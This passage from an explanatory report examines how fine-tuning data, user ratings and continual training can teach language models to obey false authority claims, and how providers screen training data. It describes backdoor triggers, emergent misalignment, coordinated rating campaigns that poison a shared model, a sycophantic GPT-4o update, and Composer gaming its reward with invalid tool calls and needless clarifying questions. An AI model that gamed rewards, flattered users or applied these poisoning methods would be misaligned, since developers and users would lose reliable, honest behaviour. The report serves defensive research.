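| GPT-4o-mini | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

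Some of the extra harm comes from the agent becoming more skilled. An agent that can't operate a website will fail at a harmful task even if it doesn't refuse, and training removes that limitation. On web tasks, GLM-4 refused 4.1% of harmful requests both before and after fine-tuning, but the share it carried out rose from 20.6% to 54.8%. Llama-3.1 more clearly became less cautious on code tasks, since its refusals almost disappeared while its score on legitimate work didn't change. Qwen2.5's refusal rate on web tasks rose from 2.7% to 11.0%, although it also carried out more harmful tasks.

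The changes again appeared at the start of the answer. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 began all its refusals of harmful web tasks with the same two words. Afterwards, it gave high probabilities to tokens that begin an action. When the researchers put a fixed refusal phrase at the start of each answer, the agent refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on legitimate web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

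The researchers' remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), adds a short passage to the start of the agent's answers and leaves its weights unchanged. A second language model proposes 5 candidate passages in each of 20 rounds. The researchers score each candidate on how often it leads the agent to refuse harmful tasks and accept legitimate ones, and use the best candidates to guide the next round. PING then uses the passage with the highest total score.

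PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 66 percentage points for web agents and 45 for code agents, while success on legitimate tasks fell by 1.8% for each. Results varied widely between models. With PING, the Llama-3.1 code agent refused 35.6% of harmful tasks and the Gemini code agent refused 69.5%. For Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers had to add the passage to the end of the user's message, because those services don't let customers write the opening of an answer. That position was much less effective on the Llama-3.1 web agent, which refused 14.3% of harmful tasks with the passage there and 79.4% with it at the start of the answer.

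An honest developer could use PING to restore some caution, but a customer who wanted the unsafe behaviour could leave it out unless the provider applied it. PING searches for text that encourages the model to refuse harmful tasks, so it might not stop a shopper who posed as a manager from getting a refund.

Removing harmful actions from the training data may not be enough either. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers generated agent training data with a model they had prompted to behave adversarially, then filtered out the harmful actions. Agents trained on the remaining data still became misaligned, meaning they behaved in ways their developers did not intend. The tendency may survive in the choice or order of tools in the data, but the researchers haven't established how.

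### Narrow training with unrelated effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this emergent misalignment. This effect goes further than the loss of refusals, because the model gives harmful suggestions in reply to innocent questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found it in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions on each subject and paired them with correct or incorrect answers. Only training on incorrect answers led to misalignment on a set of 44 unrelated test prompts. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong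 advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice.

A model can become misaligned without being given bad answers to copy. Wang's team also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for incorrect answers, and it became misaligned too. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, it sometimes referred to itself as a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" persona.

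The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They identified the features that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning. One of these, which they called a toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

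If that explanation is right, a small file can have a large effect by making the model act as a character it learned in earlier training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related changes in four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning strengthened features connected with deception and with personas people use to get around a model's limits, and weakened those connected with the assistant's own identity. An obedient identity could plausibly work in a similar way, though they did not test one.

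The form of the examples also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. By analogy, a company handbook that describes obedient staff might be much less risky as training data than chats in which the model itself obeys.

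Other researchers have questioned how general emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers after training on harmless but unusual preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, similar to the 4.0% that an earlier study had found for insecure code. A rate of a few percent may therefore reflect a general disturbance of the model rather than malice learned from the training data.

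Susceptibility also differs between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and found no clear relationship between susceptibility and size. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, with Qwen3.8-27B shifting by an average of only 0.001. Among the other six, newer models did not consistently change less. The length of training matters too, since models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) learned the task in the training file before they became misaligned.

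### Behaviour tied to a phrase or a setting

The toy model could end up refusing people who made no claim while complying with many who did. Qi and colleagues produced the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. They trained it to comply with 100 harmful requests that contained a fixed phrase and to refuse 100 that didn't. The fine-tuned model's harmfulness rate on harmful requests was 4.2% without the phrase, not far above the original model's 1.8%, and 63.3% with it. In the toy model, the fine-tuned model's two rates correspond to b ≈ −3.1 and a ≈ 3.7.

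An authority claim could serve as the trigger phrase, and people would be more likely to use it by accident. A string of unusual words works only for people who know it, but many shoppers might say that they are the manager without knowing that the model had trained on that sentence.

Later experiments suggest that the cue needn't match exactly. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When they changed these questions to mention fishing or the sea, some answers were misaligned, up to 8.7% on one question. The model had linked the bad behaviour to a subject that nobody had intended as a signal.

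The researchers got a stronger result by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, and at most 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. This link between format and misalignment could also survive later training on 10,000 benign examples. If a store trained a model on support chats that were mostly honest but included some successful impostors, the model might develop a similar hidden dependence on claims of authority.

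Dubiński's team also tested statements that present the bad behaviour in the training data as acceptable. These statements prevented misalignment in standard tests, but they became triggers for it, as did similar statements with the opposite meaning. If authority claims behaved the same way, a shopper who wrote that she was not the manager might get some of the benefit of claiming to be one. This is speculative, but a researcher could test it with few resources.

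Training a model on appropriate behaviour can also make it misbehave in other settings. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers trained models on behaviour that was appropriate in one setting, then tested them in another where it was not. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy.

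This could affect even a store whose managers sign in properly. When the model approves their larger refunds, the chats contain no false claims and every answer is authorised. But if the training file omits the sign-in record, or the model gives it little weight, the model may learn that people who talk like managers get larger refunds.

### Evidence on administrator and developer claims

The evidence for obedient identities comes from much older models than the evidence for other effects of fine-tuning.

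| Training data | Models that researchers fine-tuned |
|---|---|
| Obedient identity | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Openly harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Ordinary agent tasks | Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Narrow bad examples | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, and open-weight models as recent as Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B |
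| False claims to be an administrator or developer | None in these studies |

The identity test is still in use. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) includes it alongside prompt formats for Llama-3, Qwen and Phi-3.5 models. But the large increases, from zero to 72.1% and 87.3%, were measured in two models from 2023, and a current flagship may not show the same figures.

The two kinds of examples also teach different things. An obedient identity describes the model and implies that it should obey whoever is typing, whereas a false administrator claim describes the user. A model could learn from such a claim to obey administrators, anyone who sounds confident, or everyone. In the toy model, these outcomes correspond to different ways of dividing the change between a and b, and the identity experiments don't show how it would be divided.

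*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) gives some evidence of how models behave before this fine-tuning. It tested systems without training them, and every one rejected a bare claim to be its developer, but their responses differed sharply when the user asked them to devise a way to check the claim. This caution doesn't protect a model from fine-tuning, because the answers it is least likely to give produce the largest updates.

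In some models, the starting value of *a* probably isn't zero. *CounterSteer* (2026) examined how models respond to instructions planted in material they read, such as a document, at four levels of claimed authority. The model gpt-oss-20b followed the planted instructions more often as the claimed authority increased, while Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air complied most at levels below the highest. The same training file could therefore have quite different effects on these models.

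*CounterSteer* also found a sign that models can distinguish real authority from claimed authority. An internal signal associated with planted instructions weakened or disappeared when a legitimate message had told the model to follow the document. Merely mentioning the instructions did not weaken the signal. If fine-tuning leaves that distinction intact, examples that contrast granted and claimed authority might teach a model to respond only to granted authority.

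A direct experiment would train one copy of a model on chats in which it grants requests from users who falsely claim to be administrators, and another on the same requests without the claims. It would then test both copies with the original claim, a reworded claim, a claim to some other role, and no claim at all. It should also record who the model believes the user is separately from what the user obtains. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* points out that a model can be wrong about who someone is and still be right about what that person may have. For example, a chatbot might mistakenly call a shopper the manager but still be right to refuse her refund.

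## How conversations and ratings reach later versions of a shared model

Someone using a public chatbot has much less control over training than a customer who fine-tunes a copy of a model. The customer chooses both the prompts and the answers in the training file, while the chatbot user chooses only the prompts and can rate the answers. But if the provider trains on the chat, the effect can reach every user of a later version.

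### From a chat message to a new version

Suppose a man with a personal ChatGPT account writes that he is an OpenAI administrator and asks for something the model should decline. The model complies, and he clicks the thumbs-up. The model's weights have not changed yet, and OpenAI has only a record of the conversation and his rating.

Whether OpenAI may train on that record depends on his settings and on the fact that he rated an answer. If it may, the company still has to select the chat and prepare it. OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in training data. Anthropic separates chats from user IDs and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*

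Next, a person or a program has to turn the chat into training data. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. If a reviewer read the man's chat and wrote the refusal that the model should have given, training on that correction would make the model less likely to accept the same false claim from someone else. If a program simply counted his thumbs-up, training would have the opposite effect.

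The provider then mixes the chat with other data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public internet content, material from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. After training, the provider tests the new version and decides whether to release it.

Separating chats from accounts protects privacy but can hide coordination. Once the account IDs are gone, a thousand ratings from one person look like ratings from a thousand people, unless the provider has already counted or limited what each account contributed.

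### Data-use rules for consumer and business accounts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat personal accounts differently from business accounts, and all three make an exception for feedback.

| Provider | Personal chats | Personal chats after a rating or other feedback | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | No training by default; organisations can opt in |
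| Anthropic | May train on them if the user allows it | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | No training by default, but may train on chats submitted as feedback |
| Google | May train on them if the Keep Activity setting is on | With Keep Activity off, may still use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats to improve its models | No training outside the customer's domain without permission |

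OpenAI turns data sharing on by default for its Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can turn it off, but OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down may still send the entire conversation to training. Whatever the setting, OpenAI may also use content from personal-account sessions in Trusted Access programs such as Daybreak, which support more sensitive work, to improve its models.

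Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) lets people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company trains on their chats and coding sessions. The company keeps the data for five years if they agree and 30 days if they don't. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the company may also use chats flagged for safety review, including to train models for the team that enforces its usage policy.

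All three companies offer a kind of chat that they don't train on. OpenAI and Google call it temporary chat, and Anthropic calls it incognito. OpenAI's version loses this protection if the user saves the chat.

A store that builds its chatbot on OpenAI's API, which developers use to connect their software to the models, falls under the business rules. A shopper who falsely tells the chatbot that they are the manager won't affect OpenAI's shared model by default, even if the store later trains its own copy on the transcript. However, API customers can choose to share feedback, evaluation data and fine-tuning data with OpenAI. Anthropic's separate page for commercial customers, *Is my data used for model training?*, says that owners of Team and Enterprise plans can disable the rating buttons for everyone in their organisation.

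When developers use Google's API without paying, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allow Google to use their prompts and the model's responses to improve its products and machine learning technologies. Human reviewers may also read them. A shopper's false claim could therefore enter Google's data through a small store's chatbot if the store uses the API without paying.

These rules give people a say over their own data but do little to stop someone who wants to change the model. That person will leave data sharing on and rate every answer.

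### Memory is separate from training

If the man's chatbot has a memory feature, it might store a note that he is an administrator. That note could affect the answers in his later chats, but not in anyone else's.

OpenAI has separate settings for memory and model training. The note remains if he turns off training, and the company can still train on his chats if he turns off only memory. A temporary chat can't create new memories, but it can use existing ones if he chooses to personalise it.

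Deleting the note ends its effect on new chats. If he deletes a chat, Anthropic promises not to use it for future training, but the deletion can't remove the chat's influence from a model the company has already trained.

Memory can still affect training indirectly. If a stored note leads the model to grant a request, and the provider later trains on that chat, the model may learn from an answer that depended on the note. If the provider left the note out of the training data, the example would show the model complying for no apparent reason. Anthropic may include a user's conversation preferences with the chat, which would preserve part of the explanation.

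### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

A rating isn't an answer that a model can copy, so the provider needs a way to turn it into a score. A common method is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict ratings. Write s(x, y) for its predicted probability that a user who sent prompt x would give answer y a thumbs-up. The loss on each rating is

−log s(x, y) for a thumbs-up
−log(1 − s(x, y)) for a thumbs-down

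If 70% of the ratings for an answer are thumbs-up, the loss on those ratings is lowest when s is 0.7. The reward model can then score answers that no user has seen.

The provider uses such scores in reinforcement learning, which shifts the model's weights toward answers that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The importance given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

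A simplified version has only two signals. Let m be the main score and w the weight on user feedback:

R = (1 − w)·m + w·s

Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight w of 0.2 and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. With w at 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The order changes when w passes 3/7 (about 0.43), so a provider could make its model more flattering just by giving users' ratings more weight, without changing either signal.

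Ratings are a poor guide to how a chatbot should handle claims of authority, because they measure whether the person was satisfied, not whether they were entitled to what they got. A shopper who poses as the manager to get an oversized refund will probably be pleased if the chatbot grants it, and may give a thumbs-down if it correctly refuses. These ratings can favour compliance even if no one coordinates them.

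### A thousand coordinated ratings

Suppose a provider collects 100,000 ratings, and 1,000 of them (1%) come from a group of people who want a particular answer. If honest users give a thumbs-up 80% of the time and the group always does, overall approval rises from 80% to 80.2%, a change too small for anyone looking at the average to notice.

But the group has put all 1,000 of its ratings on one rare question, which only 50 honest users rated, so about 95% of the ratings on that question come from the group. If 5 of the 50 honest users liked the answer, its true approval is 10%. The group's positive ratings raise the measured approval to 1,005 out of 1,050, or about 96%.

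| Honest ratings on the question | Coordinated ratings | Coordinated share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 16.7% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |

Large volumes of honest feedback protect a model's answers to common questions much better than its answers to rare ones. Requests in which someone claims to be an administrator or developer are probably rare in ordinary use, so a provider may have few honest ratings of them to counter a campaign of dishonest ratings.

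The 95% is a share of ratings, not a prediction of how often the model would give the group's answer. A reward model uses the same weights for every question, so honest ratings on similar questions would lower the reward it predicts for that answer. Other reward signals might also penalise the answer. But shared weights could also spread the group's influence to related questions its members never asked.

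### Tay and the April 2025 GPT-4o update

The fear that users will teach a chatbot to misbehave goes back at least to Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day Tay was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

The public record doesn't establish that trolls retrained Microsoft's chatbot Tay, although people often cite it as an example of this. Users could get Tay to repeat their words on request, which requires no learning. Microsoft said that Tay would get smarter as people chatted with it, but never explained publicly how much of its behaviour came from new weights, stored phrases or the current conversation. Tay is therefore weak evidence about training on feedback, though it shows how quickly a group can get a public bot to say terrible things.

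The best-documented case of ratings affecting a widely used model is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. Without any attack, the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal likely amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had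 focused too much on short-term feedback.

Ratings also helped the update pass its tests. Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one, using measures that included thumbs ratings. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. If users prefer flattery, their ratings will reinforce it during training and then improve the resulting model's test results.

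To fix the model's flattery, OpenAI first changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, which altered the model's context and quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version's weights, which took about 24 hours. The flattery was easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary chats, unlike a change in whom the model obeys.

### Can one user's ratings change the model for everyone?

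*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user with no special access could plant false information in a model through prompts and ratings alone. The researchers simulated the feedback and didn't attack a live service. Most of the training examples came from a public collection of ordinary preferences, and the rest imitated a malicious user who approved of a chosen false answer and disapproved of the correct one. They trained mainly Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B.

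Their main training method, KTO, learns from ratings directly, without a separate reward model. Its loss on each answer is

L = 1 − sigmoid( f·β·(r − z₀) ), where r = log[ p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) ]

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The constant β sets how sharply the loss responds to r, and z₀ allows for the model's overall drift from its starting point. With β at 1 and z₀ at 0, the loss starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.33 if the probability of an approved answer doubles or that of a disapproved answer halves. As in ordinary fine-tuning, the loss does not depend on whether the answer is true.

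In the standard experiment, 200 of the 2,000 examples were malicious. The researchers then asked the model either to choose between a true and a false answer or to answer freely.

| Planted content | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | False answer rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts used in training | No effect with up to 5,000 examples |
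| False financial news | False answer rose from 34% to 80.7% | No effect with up to 5,000 examples |
| Code with a security check disabled | Insecure version chosen 53% of the time | Insecure version written 60% of the time |

Adding honest feedback didn't protect the model much. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, roughly the same 1% share as in the invented campaign, it still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, not their proportion. They suggest that the malicious examples all push the model in one direction, while most honest feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them.

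The results are much weaker when the model answers freely, which is how most people use a chatbot. The false facts didn't appear in these answers even when 40% of 5,000 examples were malicious. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. When the researchers put their chosen answers straight into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, the figure was 93%.

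The researchers also tried DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With DPO, about 11% of answers to two-choice questions and 5% of free answers were false. The researchers describe the effect as comparable to KTO's, but the DPO percentages look far smaller.

The code result seems more relevant to authority claims than the invented-animal result. The model could already write both versions of the code, so the ratings only had to change which one it tended to write. A model can also already grant requests, so it might be easier for ratings to change how often it obeys a supposed administrator than to teach it a new fact. However, the experiments included no authority claims, and they used 7-billion-parameter models without the safeguards that a commercial provider may have.

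Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider that checked only whether its new model was still capable would have missed the planted content.

### Models that keep learning after release

Providers accept some of this risk because users know things that test writers don't. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It may also be the only sign of a failure that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic says that data from users will help later Claude models with coding, analysis and reasoning. It also expects to get better at detecting harmful content and to flag fewer harmless conversations by mistake. Feedback could help with authority too, by revealing cases where a chatbot refused a manager who had properly signed in.

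Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has gone further than most companies in learning from use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how it trains its coding model, Composer. Developers normally train such models in simulated programming environments, but simulating the user is much harder than simulating the computer. Cursor trains on real interactions instead, and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

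Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people using the current version. Cursor's software turns users' responses into reward signals, and training adjusts all the model's weights. The company then tests the new version and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. Working quickly keeps the training data close to what the current model would produce, which makes training less likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

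The measured gains were modest. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, but they rely on what people did with the code, which is harder to fake than a click on a button.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward system. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures. They caught the second through monitoring and changed the reward. They argue that real users make cheating easier to detect,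 because people trying to get work done notice when the model stops helping. That argument is less reassuring for authority claims, because the person who benefits from the model's mistake has no reason to complain.

Researchers call it continual learning when a model keeps acquiring knowledge or skills after its initial training. Cursor's system is a deployed example from 2026, but Composer's weights stay fixed between releases. Having a model update its own weights while working with someone would be a stronger form, but this still seems to be mainly a research aim. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe using chats to improve their models through further training, which is different from changing the weights during a conversation.

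If training cycles were short, an attacker who manipulated feedback could plant a preference that took effect within hours. The company could also remove it within hours if it noticed. If it didn't, the altered model would produce the next batch of training data, and users who liked the new behaviour could strengthen it.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code may differ from everyone else's. These versions could be more useful to those organisations, but each would learn from fewer people. In a company with twenty programmers, one very active employee could supply much of the feedback.

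## Checking training examples before a job runs

Data vetting means checking training examples before using them to change a model's weights. A provider that stops a bad file at this stage doesn't pay for the training run or produce a model that someone could misuse. But the provider has to judge the file from its text, before anyone can test what the model would learn from it.

### From upload to decision

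Suppose a store uploads 200 support chats for fine-tuning, and in 10 of them a shopper gets an oversized refund by falsely claiming to be the manager. The provider first checks the file's format; OpenAI, for example, requires one conversation per line. *Vision fine-tuning*, also from OpenAI, sets further limits for files with images, such as at most 10 images per example and none in the model's answers. These rules catch broken files, but the store's file passes because a chat containing a false claim can still be correctly formatted.

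A content classifier then scores the text. This model is trained to recognise categories of harmful content and, often, to estimate how severe the harm is. Microsoft uses an ensemble of several classification models to filter prompts and answers on Azure, its cloud platform. The provider sets a severity threshold and flags any example that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

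The provider must also decide how many flagged examples a file may contain. If f is the chance that the classifier wrongly flags a harmless example, and its errors are independent, a harmless file of n examples gets at least one flag with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 harmless examples, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless file is about 10% for 200 examples, 63% for 2,000 and 99% for 10,000. A provider that rejected every file with a single flag would block most large files, even with a very accurate classifier. It could instead tolerate a few flags, drop the flagged examples and train on the rest, or ask a person to review the file.

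### Azure's check and OpenAI's

Microsoft lets Azure customers fine-tune some OpenAI models and checks their training data first. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the check covers violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If it detects harmful content above a set severity level, the training job fails, and the customer receives a message naming the categories and isn't charged for the job. If the data passes, Microsoft trains the model and then tests it separately.

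Microsoft sets the thresholds for these checks, and customers can't change them, even through the filter settings for their own deployed models. This stops someone from switching off the checks before uploading a harmful file, but it also prevents customers with a good reason to train on harmful text from doing so. Microsoft's description is undated and names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so the checks for newer models may differ.

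OpenAI handles images less drastically, scanning them before training and leaving out any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to block bots). The job can continue without them. Customers whose text files were rejected have posted the error message they received. In one thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, the stated reason is "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or an attempt to create outputs that violate them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates some flagged examples, though the message doesn't include the limit.

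OpenAI's check will soon matter less because the company is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It closed the platform to organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Microsoft has extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for its current customers, so Azure's check may outlast OpenAI's.

### Why a content classifier misses authority claims

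In the store's ten chats, a shopper politely says she is the manager and the chatbot approves a refund, which fits none of Azure's four categories. A provider could train a classifier to recognise authority claims, but the classifier would be no better than the chatbot at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

A classifier that scores one example at a time also can't measure what the examples teach together. Write g(xᵢ, yᵢ) for the harm score of example i, with prompt xᵢ and answer yᵢ. A simple rule rejects the file if

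max g(xᵢ, yᵢ) > t

where t is the threshold. If every example scores 0.02, the maximum is 0.02 whether the file holds one such example or 200. Training, by contrast, adds up the effects of the examples. With a small learning rate η, one pass through the file changes the weights by roughly

−η [ ∇L₁(θ) + ∇L₂(θ) + … + ∇Lₙ(θ) ]

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. If the gradients point in similar directions, 200 small changes add up to a large one. Researchers have built harmful training sets whose individual examples pass such checks, including several that Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested for *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*.

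Content classifiers can still be good at finding the harms they were built to find. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) checked their training data with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and with GPT-4o instructed to score harm. Both flagged 76% to 99% of the data in the sets of bad medical and financial advice. The researchers also made sets that each taught one false fact about current events. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of each of these sets and GPT-4o at most 1.2%, although training on some of them made the model broadly misaligned.

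The store could do better by comparing each answer with the store's instructions to the chatbot. If the developer message caps refunds at $50 and the chatbot approves $400, the conflict is visible in the text, even if nobody knows who the shopper was. The store could remove such chats from its logs before training. This comparison is less useful to the provider, because the store is entitled to change its refund limit and may have chosen those examples to do so.

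### Counting claims across a file

A provider can also check the whole file for recurring personas, an unusual number of claims to special rights, or many nearly identical examples. Suppose that 0.1% of examples in ordinary training files contain a claim to special rights. A file of 200 examples would then have 0.2 such examples on average, so the store's 10 stand out. If claims occurred independently at that rate, the chance of finding 10 or more would be about 2 in 100 trillion.

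That tiny probability rules out chance, but it doesn't show that anyone has done anything wrong. If a company builds a help desk for its IT administrators, everyone who uses it is an administrator. The company's examples are then not independent draws from the ordinary mix, and all 200 may contain a claim to be an administrator.

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 files, 100 from businesses like this and 5 from people planting false claims. If the count flags those 105 files and no others, it wrongly flags 100 of the 9,995 legitimate files, a false positive rate of about 1%, but 95% of the files it flags are legitimate. A provider could reasonably use the count to choose files for review, but automatically rejecting every flagged file would block twenty honest customers for each dishonest one.

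Repeated instructions are just as ambiguous. OpenAI's guide recommends them, so a customer whose examples repeat a persona 200 times may only be following the guide.

Near-duplicates have the same problem. A simple measure of how alike two texts are is their Jaccard similarity:

J = words in both texts ÷ words in either text

A strict limit on near-duplicates would reject examples from OpenAI's own tutorial. Its weather-tool file has a question about Boston in one example and one about Chicago in another. The two questions share five of seven words, a similarity of 0.71. The full records are even more similar because they include the same description of the tool.

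### Screening with persona vectors

Counting words won't catch a file that teaches deference without using the expected phrases. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, can be used to examine the model's internal response to the examples instead. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as dishonesty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. The software has the model produce answers with and without the trait, then subtracts one average activation from the other to get the vector, v, much as Leong's team did with harmful and harmless requests.

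To screen a training example, the provider compares the answer in the file, y, with the answer the model would have given itself, y′. Write a(x, y) for the activation on prompt x and answer y. The projection difference is

[ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ] · v / |v|

The score measures how much further the training answer lies along the trait's direction than the model's own answer does. In an invented example with two activation values, the direction v is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the activation is (2, 1) for the training answer and (1, 0) for the model's own, the difference is (1, 1). Its dot product with v is 7, and dividing by v's length gives a score of 1.4. A positive score suggests that the example would push the model toward the trait. According to the textbook, this check can catch problems that content filters based on language models miss.

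Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the limits of such screening. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports at several levels of wrongness. Misalignment generally rose with the wrongness of the training answers. For mathematics, the share of the model's answers that were misaligned rose from 4% to over 60%. The training data's scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose too, so in this experiment the vectors were useful for detecting the risk before training.

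Persona vectors were less useful when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught a model the same false claim in two ways. One set of training examples instructed the model to assert the claim, and the other described a world in which it was true. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims tested, apparently because the model still represented the truth internally while asserting the false claim. Both sets scored higher on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than matching sets of true statements, but about the same as each other. The researchers concluded that persona vectors detect falsehood but don't predict how much misalignment it will cause.

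A provider could try the method on authority claims by describing a trait such as "grants requests because the user claims special rights". The false-fact experiments don't show whether this would work, because their falsehoods were in the answers and contradicted facts from the model's earlier training. That training doesn't cover whether a particular shopper is a manager. A vector for deference might also give high scores to the IT help desk's file, in which obeying administrators is correct.

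### Predicting the model's behaviour without training it

Other researchers have tried to predict the result of training directly. In one approach, the model processes the training examples, and its average activation serves as a summary of the file. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, add this summary to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

new activation = old activation + k · (average activation on the training file)

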